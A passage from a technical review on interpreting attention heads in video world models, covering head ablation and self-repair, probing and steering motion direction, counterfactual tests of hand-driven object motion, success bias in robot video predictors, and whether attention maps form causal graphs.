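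Finding these two groups of heads does not isolate a head that uses the gripper's motion to predict the object's. The next-interaction heads depend on a destination. The motion heads follow everything that moves, so removing one deletes what it carries about the gripper, the object and the rest of the scene.

A more specific test would block only the attention from the object's tokens to the gripper's tokens, so the head could still match the object with itself and the gripper with itself. In a two-armed robot, blocking attention from the object to the idle gripper instead would be a good control. In both cases, the researcher would measure the error in the object's predicted path.

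*Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (2026) describes a more suitable model for this test. It receives the robot's motion as part of the video and predicts how the scene responds, so the gripper would follow the same path with and without the intervention. Zero-WAM is less suitable because it predicts both the gripper's path and the object's, and a change in one may alter the other. If the object stayed behind only when the researcher blocked its attention to the moving gripper in the selected heads, and blocking the same link in randomly chosen heads in the same layers had little effect, the selected heads would be passing on information necessary for predicting the object's movement. If blocking the selected heads changed nothing, the information might still have taken an indirect route.

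The best candidates for this test are heads in which the object's tokens attend strongly to the gripper. These heads may belong to neither group.

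## How a head's role depends on the rest of the network and on the data

Removing a hand-following head may have little effect even if the model normally uses it, because other heads can compensate. A name such as "next-interaction head" is based on what the head does in videos of robots handling objects, and it may do something else in other videos.

### When other heads make up for a missing one

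*The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes compensation in large language models. When the researchers ablated one layer of attention heads, a later layer appeared to take over its function. Measuring a layer's importance by its direct contribution to the answer therefore gave a different result from measuring how much worse the answer became without that layer.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) uses the difference to measure the compensation. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the score of the right word, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2. Then

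self-repair = direct effect − observed loss = 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3

A researcher who measured only the loss would credit the head with 40% of its contribution.

It is natural to imagine a spare part that switches on when another fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. They gave four language models true and false statements and varied the strength λ of the signal from the neurons that mattered most for the verdict. The value is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. In this range, the contribution of a later component r to the right verdict followed almost a straight line:

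E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

A component with a negative slope γ, which Ahmad and colleagues call a counterweight, works against the signal even in the intact model. With made-up values of 0.5 for own and −2 for γ, the component contributes −1.5 in the intact model and 0.5 once the signal is gone, a gain of 2. If the removed neurons had contributed 5 directly, removing them would lower the verdict by only 3, although every remaining component works as before. Zero, mean and resampled ablation can disagree because each leaves λ at a different value.

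Of the 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. That proportion may not hold in general, because the researchers chose components whose output clearly promotes or suppresses words for truth and falsity. If video transformers also contain counterweights, removing a hand-following head could have a small effect even if no other head holds a copy of its information.

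Removing two heads, H and G, separately and then together gives a better idea of how they are related:

interaction = effect(H and G) − effect(H) − effect(G)

Here are some made-up increases in the error of a cup's predicted motion, in pixels:

| Relation between the heads | Without H | Without G | Without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They do unrelated work | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Either can supply the hand's position | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3 | 2.8 |
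| H passes the hand's position on to G | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

A researcher who tested heads only one at a time would wrongly dismiss both heads in the second row. A model with 384 heads has 73,536 pairs of heads, so researchers can rarely test them all. Three or more heads may also share a function.

In image models, too, a head's role depends on the rest of the network and on the data. *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?* (2023) notes that a head may become important only after another is pruned. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) found that in an image classifier, the joint contributions of pairs of heads largely cancel out, and the main pattern in them changes sign from image to image.

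In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) looked for sets of heads that together are enough for a task. They multiplied each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1 and trained the gates while keeping the language model frozen. One version of the training nudged every gate towards 0 and another towards 1. A head helps with the task if its gate stays open despite the nudge towards 0, and it interferes if its gate stays closed despite the nudge towards 1. If the gate follows the nudge in both versions, the head is irrelevant.

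The researchers repeated the training from ten random starts. Across all tasks, 84% of heads helped or interfered in at least one run. In most of the models, fewer than 5% of heads helped in every run on syntax and common-sense questions. On mathematics, the share was 18–38%. The models contain several sets of heads, with little overlap, that can each do a task. More heads are indispensable when the task is harder. The same training could be applied to a video model, using its error on the object's motion. If a hand-following head's gate stayed open in only some of the runs, the model would have substitutes for that head.

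### 3,000 random ablations in video encoders

Yang and colleagues measured this dependence in four video encoders with 384 heads each. They ran 3,000 trials per model. In each trial, they replaced the outputs of 96 randomly chosen heads with averages, trained a new linear classifier on the encoder's features and recorded the drop in accuracy. A head's importance is the average drop over the roughly 750 trials in which it was replaced. The score therefore reflects a head's contribution when 95 other heads have also been replaced.

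They ranked the heads by their importance for recognising ten actions from Something-Something V2, then removed the top quarter and tested the encoders on other tasks as well. The object task uses videos of nine activities with instruments. The direction task is to tell whether someone pushes or pulls an object to the left or right, and the outcome task is to tell whether an action succeeds.

| Change in accuracy (points) | Action | Object | Direction | Outcome |
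|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | −34.3 | −30.6 | −31.1 | −19.3 |
| VideoMAE | −25.7 | −51.6 | −10.0 | −11.8 |
| V-JEPA 2 | −27.9 | −26.6 | −20.7 | −16.1 |
| VideoMAE V2 | −23.9 | −11.1 | −8.9 | −6.1 |

V-JEPA lost 31.1 points on the direction task, leaving it with an accuracy of at most 68.9%, where guessing gives 50%. Removing the bottom quarter of heads did little harm and often improved accuracy, by as much as 12.9 points for V-JEPA 2 on actions.

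V-JEPA's encoder needs its top heads, as a set, about as much for recognising activities with instruments as for telling which way an object moves. A head in that set that attends to hands may therefore not be specialised for hand-driven motion. When Yang and colleagues ranked the heads again on the object task, the top quarter shared 34 to 57 heads with the top quarter for actions, depending on the model, compared with 24 expected by chance. Many important heads are useful for video in general, and a head has a special role in hand-driven motion only if removing it hurts performance there more than on other tasks. The researchers didn't rank heads by the direction task, so their results don't identify the heads that matter most for it.

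Each trial uses a new linear classifier that can adapt to the changed features, so a drop in accuracy shows that a linear classifier can no longer find the information. A predictor or robot controller trained on the intact features can't adapt and might do worse after the same ablation.

### Short-range heads and the MLPs after them

Scoring heads one at a time underestimates the importance of some groups. Yang and colleagues sorted V-JEPA's heads by the average spatial distance between a token and the tokens it attends to. Removing the quarter with the shortest distances lowered the model's action recognition score by 43.6 points, compared with 34.3 for removing the quarter with the highest individual importance. Removing the short-range quarter also hurt action recognition more than removing the most important quarter did in V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE V2, and about as much in VideoMAE.

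One reason may be that information can cross the picture in short steps. The researchers kept either the 192 heads with the shortest distances or the 192 with the longest, changed the central token by 2% of its length and measured the response at the edge of the frame. In early layers, the response was stronger with the long-range heads. In deeper layers, the gap closed, and then the response became stronger with the short-range heads. The attention ratio would also miss this indirect route from a hand to a distant cup.

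Much of what these heads do doesn't require following anything. Yang and colleagues gave the removed heads fixed attention patterns, such as "a little from each neighbouring patch", that stayed the same for every video. The heads still mixed values from the current video. This recovered 56% of the loss for the short-range quarter, about 24 of the 43.6 points, but only 27% for the quarter with the highest importance. A head with a fixed pattern will carry information from a hand to a cup whenever the two are close together, just as it will from a spoon to a bowl. Heads that depend on attention that changes with the video are better candidates for following a hand.

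A head's importance also depends on the MLP that follows it in the same layer. The researchers removed V-JEPA's heads one at a time and measured how much the tokens changed, first right after attention and then after the MLP. The rank correlation between this change and the head's importance was −0.05 after attention and −0.21 after the MLP, with negative values because rank 1 is the most important head. Both correlations are weak, but the size of the change is almost unrelated to importance until the MLP has processed it. Turning off a layer's MLP also changed the order of importance among some of the heads in that layer.

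In another test, Yang and colleagues kept only the less important half of the heads and retrained just the MLPs, using V-JEPA's original objective and no labels. Accuracy partly recovered, so the less important heads had carried useful information that the original MLPs had not made easy to read. Similarly, a hand-following head may write the hand's position into the residual stream but still score low because later layers make little use of it.

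A head's importance is also hard to infer from its other properties. Yang and colleagues trained a model to predict importance from up to ten properties, including attention distance, output size and depth. The correlation between predicted and actual importance ranks was 0.28 for V-JEPA and 0.36 to 0.42 for the other three encoders.

### Where the direction of motion becomes readable

Joseph and colleagues looked for where in the network information about motion direction and physical possibility appears. They made 392 videos of a ball rolling across a floor, filmed from above, with eight directions, seven speeds and seven starting points. They also used IntPhys, which tests models on possible and impossible events. In V-JEPA 2, probes could tell the two kinds of event apart only from about a third of the way through the network, where accuracy jumped from about 50% to 85–95%. Probes could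 also reliably read the ball's direction from that depth. The largest VideoMAE V2 showed a similar transition, but the smaller ones didn't.

Before this depth, information about direction was fragmented and tied to particular places in the frame. After it, a probe could read the direction from a single patch, and a probe trained on one half of the frame worked on the other half. This makes attention maps harder to interpret, because in later layers a head may be able to pick up the ball's direction from a patch that doesn't show the ball. If the same is true of hands, a head could carry the hand's direction without attending to the hand.

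Joseph and colleagues then tested whether direction depends on attention to nearby tokens. In the layers around the transition, they set the attention weights on all tokens within a certain distance to zero and scaled up the rest. They defined distance either in space, counted in patches, or in time, counted in steps of two frames. They measured how well probes could read the ball's direction (scored by R², where 1 is perfect), tell possible from impossible events, and classify still images from ImageNet.

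| Attention removed | Direction (R²) | Possible or impossible | Still images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Within 3 patches | 0.95 | 67.2% | 33.3% |
| Within 1 time step | 0.94 | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Both | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

Removing either kind of attention alone lowers performance on direction by only 0.02 or 0.03, but removing both lowers it by 0.83 and nearly destroys it. The joint loss is 0.78 more than the sum of the separate losses, as expected if each kind can stand in for the other. On possible and impossible events, the losses come closer to adding up. Removing both kinds lowers performance by 16.6 points, which is 3.6 more than the sum of the separate losses. How replaceable a part is can therefore depend on the task.

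The stable image scores make general damage unlikely, but the combined mask is broad. For a patch in the middle of the 14 × 14 grid, the area within three patches covers 29 of 196 positions, and one time step on either side covers 3 of 8 time steps. Together, these remove nearly half of all tokens. Masking the same number of distant tokens would show whether nearness is what matters. The experiment also applied the mask across the layers rather than to chosen heads, so it can't show which heads carry the direction.

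A single head probably couldn't supply all the information about direction. To count the dimensions that encode direction, Joseph and colleagues trained a probe for it, removed the part of the features that the probe used, trained another probe on the rest, and continued until the probes failed. By their main estimate, direction took up roughly 40 to 50 dimensions around the transition and up to 80 near the output. With a stricter stopping rule, the count was 136 in layer 8 of V-JEPA 2 Large. A head in this model can write to at most 1,024/16 = 64 dimensions, so other heads or MLPs must have written some of the information.

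The experiments also show that naming a part after one task is risky. Performance on both direction and the possible–impossible judgement fell without local attention, but the two kinds of information occupy different subspaces of the residual stream, which overlap no more than random subspaces of the same size. A researcher who tested only one of the tasks would have given this attention step a narrower name.

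The choice of test videos matters too. *What, Where, and How* (Musa, Forghani and colleagues, 2026) applied similar probes to V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE V2 but used IntPhys 2, which has more varied scenes and more complex violations. The probes were close to chance on the violations in every layer, but they recognised camera movements well, with average scores above 90 on a scale where guessing gives 50. The study used linear probes on features averaged over the clip, and more flexible probes might find more. Still, the general sense of physical possibility that seemed to appear on the older test may be limited to simpler scenes. Because the camera signal is strong, a head that seems to respond to the hand's direction in hand-held footage may be responding to the camera's.

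### Changing directions in the residual stream

Researchers can also change the stored information instead of removing heads. Joseph and colleagues tried to turn the ball's apparent direction to 90° by altering V-JEPA 2's features in layer 8. They measured the result with a separate probe that they had trained on other videos. Without the intervention, its readings were 82.9° from the target on average. Changing the features along the axes of one to five probes left the error above 50°, but using 20 probes reduced it to 11.9°. The separate probe's readings show that the change reached more than the probes used to make it.

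*Causal State Variables in V-JEPA 2 Latents*, a 2026 workshop paper, reports that information about the direction of motion appears earlier than Joseph and colleagues found. In synthetic clips with eight directions of motion, a probe identified the direction with 96% accuracy at layer 4 of 24 and 100% by layer 7. Choosing among eight directions is easier than estimating an angle, which may explain part of the difference. Both studies found the information widely spread, in this case over 57% of the dimensions. Removing the motion subspace at layer 7 had 43 times the effect of removing random directions in the synthetic clips, but only 5.3 times the effect in real videos from the Kinetics collection. The subspace still matters in ordinary video, but it stands out much less than the synthetic clips suggest.

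The evidence for steering a model's physical expectations is weaker. Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, trained a probe to tell possible from impossible events in a 12-layer VideoMAE. The probe was right about 70% of the time at layer 5, its best layer, and almost as often at layer 0. Alam then added a multiple of the probe's weight vector w to every token:

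x′ = x + αw/‖w‖

With α at 5, the average probability of "impossible" rose from 0.595 to 1. With α at −5, it fell to about 0.

The vector came from the same probe that measured its effect. The probe's score is w·x + b, so adding the vector at layer 5 raises the score by α‖w‖ whatever the video shows. Adding it in layers 6 to 11 can't change the score, because the probe reads layer 5. The lack of effect there is therefore not evidence that the physics representation sits in the earlier layers, as Alam concluded. Adding vectors in layers 0 to 4 was the informative test, and it did change the score at layer 5. Random vectors of the same length would show whether the direction mattered.

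A steered vector, like a patched one, may fall outside the range the model normally produces. Musa and colleagues moved V-JEPA 2's features from one moment of a clip to another, either in a straight line or along a curve through the features in between. In nearly all the layers they tested, the straight line took the features further from those of real frames than the curve did. Alam's method moves every token in a straight line, as do many steering methods for language models.

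Each kind of intervention answers a different question:

| What the researcher changes | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One head | Whether the model can do without it | Whether the head carries the information anyway |
| A set of heads | Whether the model needs some of them | Which ones it needs |
| Attention over a certain distance | Whether information has to travel that way | Which heads carry it |
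| A subspace of the residual stream | Whether a readout or later layers use what is stored there | Which heads wrote it, and from which tokens |

Researchers can combine the first and last of these. After finding a subspace for the hand's direction, they can measure how much of a head's output o falls within it:

share = ‖Po‖²/‖o‖²

where P projects a vector onto the subspace. For a subspace with k of the stream's d dimensions, a random vector has an expected share of k/d. With 136 of 1,024 dimensions, that is 13%, so a head with a share of 15% would be unremarkable. A head with a high share that also attends to the hand is a good candidate for removal or patching. A low share doesn't rule a head out, because an MLP may convert its output into a readable form later.

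### The same head on other data

In language models, a head's apparent role can depend heavily on the data used to study it. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present a tool from the AI company Anthropic that displays what a head does across a broad sample of text. They used it to re-examine heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier work had studied on narrow tasks, and found that the heads' behaviour on the full range of text rarely matched what those tasks had suggested.

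Earlier work had found that one head helped compute the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. On broader text, it also connected the two parts of long words and the two parts of years such as 1776, which the model splits into "1" and "776". When Luger and colleagues plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs, the three behaviours formed separate clusters. The head attended strongly for years up to 1986 but not for later ones. Nobody could have seen this from the first examples, so even a correct description of a head can be incomplete.

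A second head appeared to find whatever earlier content the model was about to repeat. It had at first seemed to select the answer to multiple-choice questions, which is one case of this, and that description was accurate for the data used to find the head. But none of the examples that activated it most strongly contained a multiple-choice question.

The third case shows that a head can attend to a word for reasons that aren't apparent from the word itself. In sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, the head attended most from the country's name to the one foreign city in 98% of 185 tests. In ordinary text about a trip to Zambia, the same head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a", to which an earlier head had copied information about Zambia. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

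This doesn't prove that heads in video models behave the same way, but video researchers also face the problem of narrow data. Nearly every clip in Something-Something shows a person handling an object, so almost any head that responds to movement will respond to hands there. These clips make up only about 190 of the more than one million hours in V-JEPA 2's training data, although training may have used them more often than their length suggests. Other training videos also show hands, but the model learned from a lot of video without hands too.

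To check whether a head responds only to hands, researchers can also test it on clips without them. They can take a random sample of the training videos, find the pairs of tokens for which the head's output is largest, and see what those tokens show. If hands appear in 5% of the sampled clips but in 20% of the clips with the strongest responses, they are four times as common there as in the whole sample, but 80% of the strongest responses still involve something else. On Something-Something alone, the share with hands would be close to 100%, because nearly all of that dataset's clips show hands.

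Clips without hands help show whether "hand-following" is the right name for the head. The name fits best if the head stays inactive in all of them. If it attends to a foot kicking a ball, a bat hitting one and a dog pulling a lead, it may respond to whatever sets things in motion, and "hand-following" describes a special case. If it attends to flags, waves and passing cars, a simpler explanation is that it responds to movement. It may also do something unrelated, such as following the edge of the picture when the camera pans. Plotting the queries, keys and outputs from both kinds of clip together can suggest whether these are separate behaviours, though Luger and colleagues treat such plots only as a source of hypotheses.

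Some strong responses will occur at patches that show nothing of interest, like the "a" in the text about Zambia. Researchers can look for earlier heads that attend from such a patch to a moving object and check what those heads write to the patch. Otherwise, they may dismiss the response as noise or take it as evidence that the head doesn't follow moving things.

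## Changing the hand in the video to test for a cause

When people handle things on film, the hand and the object usually move together. Attending to the hand therefore helps a model predict the object's motion, even if the model doesn't represent the hand as the cause. Attention to the hand in ordinary footage can't show whether it does.

Suppose an object moves with the hand in 95 of 100 training clips, and in the other five the hand passes by without touching it. A model could learn that objects move the way nearby hands move, which is right in 95 clips. It could instead learn that objects move when a hand pushes them, which is right in all 100, but this rule does better than the first in only five clips.

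Removing a head doesn't solve this problem, because both rules use the hand's direction. If a head supplies that direction, removing it will make the prediction worse under either rule. Patching in the hand's direction from another clip will also turn the object's predicted path under either rule. These interventions change the model but leave the hand and the object moving together in the video.

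Even a model that generates convincing interactions may not have learned what causes the motion. *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* lists as a limitation that its model learns correlations between interacting objects, not causal relationships.

### Changing the video

Comparing ordinary clips, such as real and pretended pushes, helps distinguish the rules, but the clips also differ in other ways. A stricter test keeps the scene the same and changes only what the hand does.

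*What If* (2025) describes a model that receives a single image and, optionally, a "poke", a specified movement of one point, and predicts how other points might move. In one example, the image shows two hands, one holding a cup. The model predicts that the cup will very probably move with the hand holding it, but will stay still if the other hand moves. A model that moved objects along with any hand would get the second case wrong. This single example doesn't measure how often the model is right.

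Playing a clip backwards is an easier change. In *YoCausal*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) added the same noise to forward and reversed clips and measured how well 13 video diffusion models could remove it. The share of clips with a larger error in reverse shows how sensitive a model is to the direction of time. They computed this share separately for clips with a clear cause and effect, such as a hammer shattering a vase, and clips without one, such as a car cruising along a road. A model sensitive to causes should have a higher share on the first kind. LTX-Video and HunyuanVideo ranked high on sensitivity to the direction of time but low on the difference between the two shares. But reversal can't show whether a model represents a hand as the cause of a cup's movement, because the hand and the cup still move together.

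### Revealing where the hand went

*Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that gives a model the hand's movement and has it predict the object's. The paper's Zero-shot World Model (ZWM) learns from pairs of frames 150 to 450 milliseconds apart. It receives the whole first frame and a random 10% of the patches in the second, and predicts the rest. The first frame shows what everything looks like, so the patches from the second mainly add information about movement. BabyZWM, the version most relevant here, learned from 868 hours of video from cameras worn by 34 young children.

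The test uses photographs of a hand and one or two objects on a table:

1. The model receives the complete first frame.
2. The researchers reveal a square of 32 × 32 pixels from the second frame, at the place the hand has reached. People chose these squares carefully so that they wouldn't give away the object's new position.
3. They also reveal squares at the border of the second frame, which look the same as before. These indicate that the camera and the lighting haven't changed, so the model has less reason to treat the hand's shift as camera movement.
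4. The rest of the second frame, including the object, stays hidden, and the model predicts it.
5. The prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the real second frame than to the first.

Aw and colleagues describe the revealed hand as a change from a run in which the hand's movement is unknown. But they compute their scores by comparing the prediction with the two real frames, and they don't report the difference between runs with and without the revealed hand. That difference would measure the hand's effect more directly. If the model predicted that a cup would move 12 pixels with the hand revealed and 2 pixels without it, the revealed hand would account for 10 of those 12 pixels.

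The benchmark has 100 pairs of frames, each tested with eight random masks. The larger BabyZWM was right in 95% of cases by pixel error and 99% by a measure of perceptual similarity. The researchers scored V-JEPA 2 on its own features because it doesn't generate pixels, and its Large version reached 96%. A V-JEPA 2 model trained on the children's videos reached 37%.

These figures cover the whole image, so a model gets some credit for drawing the hand in its new place even if it leaves the object behind. A second score covers only the handled object. If d is the difference in optical flow between two images, then

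closeness = d(prediction, first frame) / [d(prediction, first frame) + d(prediction, second frame)]

It is 0 if the model predicts no change and 1 if it predicts the real outcome. The larger BabyZWM averaged 0.85:

| What the scene tests | Closeness for the handled object |
|---|---|
| An object moves as a whole | 0.93 |
| An object falls when its support goes away | 0.79 |
| An object moves with the one underneath it | 0.74 |
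| A pushed object sets another moving | 0.89 |
| An object stays still when a separate one moves | 0.90 |

The last two situations best distinguish between the rules. A model that moved everything in the hand's direction would fail when the second object should stay still, but BabyZWM's error for that object was only 1.1 pixels. A model that moved only what the hand touches would fail when the first object pushes the second. BabyZWM was right in 86% of these cases under a stricter criterion that also covers the second object.

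This is good evidence that BabyZWM doesn't simply move everything with the hand, but weaker evidence that it distinguishes a push from a near miss, because the hand always moves something in these scenes. A rule that nearby things move together could still explain much of the result. In an extra test without hands, the researchers moved one object into another. BabyZWM predicted that a heavy object would displace a light one, but a light object would come to rest against a heavy one. That difference is hard to explain by nearness alone, but the researchers tested only 12 scenes and judged the results by eye.

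Aw and colleagues also report several heads that follow the hand while the model predicts the object. In deeper layers, the moved object's patch gave more attention, averaged over all heads, to the hand patches than to border patches or random patches. This comparison favored the hand patches because they were the only ones in the second frame with direct information about movement. The random patches were hidden, and the border patches hadn't changed. A head that attends to any visible change would produce the same pattern. The researchers caution that attention is an indirect measure and that further work is needed to establish whether these heads matter for the predictions.

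### Inferring the hand's motion from the object's

Liu and colleagues trained their generator, MoRight, to infer an object's motion from a hand's and a hand's motion from an object's. It received the active motion (the hand's) in 80% of training examples and the passive motion (the object's) in 20%. They tested it on 50 cooking videos by comparing the paths of points in the generated and real videos. The median error was 4.3 pixels when the model received the active motion and 7.3 when it received the passive motion. The difference may reflect the smaller number of passive examples in training, but inferring the hand's motion is also a less well-defined task, since many hand movements can move a teapot in the same way. Without the split into active and passive motion during training, the error was 5.1 pixels, so the split helped a little. It hardly changed the score for physical common sense,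 which was 0.88 with the split and 0.87 without.

*Grasping the Future* (2026) describes a similar model for three-dimensional motion. The model can predict an object's path from the path of the hands, or the reverse.

A model can generate the hand's motion from the object's, or the object's from the hand's, just by having learned which hand and object paths occur together. In MoRight's cooking test, the motions come from real interactions, so a model that always moved the food along with the hand could score well. A better test would use a hand path that stops short of a teapot and check whether the teapot stays still. MoRight's other failures suggest that the teapot might not always stay still: in some generated videos, two kebabs merge into one, a football disappears, or an extra hand appears.

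### When the gripper misses

Robot recordings include many failed attempts, so researchers can compare a model's prediction with what happened. In *WorldOracle*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave video models the first frame of a recording and the robot's exact sequence of actions, and the models predicted the rest of the video. The tasks were picking up fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers, and about 40% of the attempts in the test recordings failed. In one example, the real gripper closes without catching the fruit, but the predicted video shows the gripper picking it up.

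To measure position, the researchers matched visual features of the real arm and object to features in the predicted frames. A high score means the match is clear and close to the real position. In the first 30 seconds of recordings from one robot, Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 on the arm and 45.4 on the handled object. An older model, IRASim, scored 78.8 and 29.1. All the models scored higher on the arm or hand than on the object, for every robot and for human hands.

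Part of the gap comes from the task, because the models receive the arm's actions but have to work out the object's motion. Small objects may also be harder to match. Some errors, though, are failures to predict what the arm does to the object. In one prediction, the arm follows its real path closely (80.8), but a drawer that the robot closed in the real video stays open.

A separate score measures whether the model shows the right outcome. A model that always showed success would be right in roughly 60% of attempts, since about 40% fail. Four of the five models tested on this robot scored between 51 and 56 out of 100, and the best, GE-Sim 2.0, scored 73. The comparison with 60% is rough because the score averages several criteria per attempt, but it suggests that most of these models are poor at distinguishing a grasp from a miss.

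The bias towards success probably comes from the training data. In a case from *MiraBench* (2026), a robot fails to lift a milk carton, but the model generates a clean lift. *MiraBench* attributes this to the model having seen mostly successful attempts. About 20% of the attempts in WorldOracle's training recordings were poor or failed, so a moderate number of failures doesn't seem to be enough to remove the bias.

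Training on more failures may reduce the bias toward success. *Beyond the Happy Path* (2026) describes training data from simulated grasps that vary in gripper position, angle and closing time, including some that make no contact. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) shows generated videos in which faulty actions lead to failures, so the bias can be avoided. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports more plausible interactions after further training on actions that differ from the recorded ones, but notes that predictions can still be physically wrong when something blocks the camera's view.

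A model that follows the hand well also doesn't necessarily predict the object well. Across 11 models in *HandWorldBench* (2026), the rank correlation between control of the hand's pose and progress in the object's state was −0.345. That is too few models to conclude that the two skills conflict, but there is no sign that they improve together.

A head could follow a gripper perfectly even in a model that predicts fruit will rise after the gripper has missed it. Researchers who removed that head and tested the model only on successful grasps might conclude that the head helps the model understand grasping, so the test clips need to include misses.

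### Objects hidden in a hand or a box

Hands often cover the objects they move. If a model loses track of an object once it is out of sight, it can't use the hand's path to predict where the object will reappear. In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested whether V-JEPA 2 keeps track of a ball hidden in computer-generated scenes. They made two versions of each scene, with and without the ball, that differed only inside the hidden region, and checked which version the model's prediction for that region resembled more.

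Just after a moving ball disappeared, the second-largest V-JEPA 2 model's prediction was closer to the version with the ball in 92% of scenes. About 0.3 seconds later, this was true in none of them. The model did better with a stationary ball, averaging 41%. When a box closed over the ball, carried it along and then reopened, the model predicted the ball in at most 5% of scenes.

A probe on the encoder's tokens for the box could still tell whether the ball was inside, with 91–100% accuracy for 3.5 seconds. The encoder's probe for the ball, when applied to the predictor's output, found the ball in only 2% of scenes after half a second and in none later. An encoder head could therefore carry information about a hidden object even if the predictor hardly uses that information. Cosmos-Predict1, an earlier model than Cosmos 3, retained a ball in a stationary box but not in a moving one.

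The result depends on how the researchers hide the ball. When they also hid 90% of the rest of the scene, as in V-JEPA 2's training, the same model tracked a moving ball for 1.1 seconds. Brief training on synthetic boxes raised the success rate for balls in boxes to 100%, so the weakness isn't built into this kind of model.

With real hands, the encoder itself lost information about the object. Xie and Alanwar added a coin to an open palm in existing videos. A probe detected the coin with 75–89% accuracy while the palm was open, but only 56–59% once the hand had closed. They then trained a predictor on clips in which the hand had either held a coin or never held one. The predictor learned a shortcut: if the hand had ever held a coin, it would reveal one. When someone removed the coin before the hand closed, the predictor still predicted a coin every time. The shortcut disappeared after the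 researchers added clips of coins being removed and trained the encoder as well, though they could check this on only a few real events.

The coin experiment shows why a test needs a condition that breaks the usual link between hand and object. It also means that a weak effect of the hand may have nothing to do with causes, because the model may have lost track of an object that the fingers covered.

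### Changing the hand and removing the head together

Changing the hand shows whether the model's prediction depends on it, and removing a head shows whether the prediction depends on that head. Combining the two in a two-by-two design shows how much of the hand's effect depends on the head. Here are some made-up predictions of how far an object will move, in pixels:

| | Hand still | Hand pushes | Effect of the hand |
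|---|---|---|---|
| Head intact | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Head removed | 1 | 4 | 3 |

The effect of the hand is the difference between the first two columns. It falls from 9 pixels to 3 without the head, so

loss = (10 − 1) − (4 − 1) = 6

In this example, two-thirds of the hand's effect depends on the head. Other heads may supply the remaining 3 pixels. The test includes the still hand because removing a head might shift every prediction. If the values without the head were 4 and 13, the hand's effect would still be 9 pixels.

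But removing the head could also cause a similar loss by damaging the model's motion predictions in general. If it shrank all predicted movement by 60%, the values would be 0.4 and 4, and the effect of the hand would fall from 9 to 3.6. To rule this out, the researcher can add a toy car rolling across the same table. If the car's predicted movement stays at 10 pixels without the head while the pushed object's falls to 4, the loss is specific to the pushed object. Repeating the measurements with random heads from the same layers would show how unusual the loss is.

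The design so far still can't separate a push from movement nearby. For that, it needs a third condition in which the hand makes the same movement but misses the object. The numbers below are again made up, and each group of three gives the object's predicted movement when the hand is still, misses and pushes:

| Head intact | Head removed | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 10 | 1, 1, 4 | The model moves the object only for a push, and it relies on the head to do so |
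| 1, 9, 10 | 1, 3, 4 | The model moves the object with any nearby hand, and the head supplies the hand's movement |
| 1, 1, 10 | 1, 9, 10 | The head helps the model recognise a miss |
| 1, 1, 10 | 1, 1, 10 | The model can do without the head in these scenes |

A researcher who left out the case where the hand misses would get the same numbers for the first two rows. The head in the third row would seem to have no role, even though the model can't keep the object still without it when the hand misses.

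The model has to be able to see that the hand misses the cup. If a token covers 16 × 16 pixels, a gap of five pixels between the fingers and the cup may fall inside one token. A wider gap is easier to see, but it also puts the hand further away, so a model that only uses distance could pass the test. One solution is to start with the hand touching the cup in both conditions. An open hand moving right will push the cup if it starts on the cup's left side, and leave it behind if it starts on the right. The hand's movement and its initial distance from the cup are then the same in both conditions.

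With video generators, two predictions can also differ in ways that don't follow from the change in the scene. In *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (2026), a version of Cosmos 3 generated many extra balls when one support was removed from a scene, although the balls had nothing to do with the support. Using the same starting noise for each pair and averaging over many scenes would reduce these unrelated differences. Measuring a part of the scene that the hand can't affect would show how much of the unrelated difference remains.

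BabyZWM would be a good model for a first test because it makes a single prediction without random noise, and the revealed square determines where the hand goes. Its smaller version also has only 288 heads, and Aw and colleagues have released the model and the test scenes. Researchers would need to photograph new scenes in which the hand misses, then remove the heads that follow the hand and repeat the predictions.

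## Whether attention weights can be read as a causal graph

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to whatever it affects. An attention map has a similar form, since it gives a number for every pair of tokens. There are good reasons to think the two might match. Any information that passes from a hand's tokens to a cup's must go through attention. The weights change from moment to moment, as contacts between objects do. And because training rewards accurate prediction, it favors attention to whatever makes the cup move.

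Attention weights are most likely to be readable as a causal graph in models with one token per object, where a large weight connects two whole objects. Researchers who use these models also often know the true graph, because they wrote the rules of the simulated world.

### The ball that changes colour

Wu, Yoon and Ahn (2021), in *Generative Video Transformer*, trained a model on videos of four bouncing balls. An encoder turns each ball in each frame into a token, and a transformer with 15 layers predicts the tokens of the next frame. Every colour has a number: blue is 0, red 1, yellow 2, violet 3 and cyan 4. When a ball hits a wall, it changes colour by this rule:

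new colour = (own colour + colour of the ball it last touched) mod 5

Here "mod 5" means the remainder after division by 5. In Wu and colleagues' example, a red ball that last touched a violet one hits a wall. Since 1 + 3 = 4, it turns cyan. In the seventh layer, the ball's largest attention weights are on itself in the preceding frames and on the violet ball several frames back. The ball's past positions help the model predict where it will go, and the violet ball determines its new colour.

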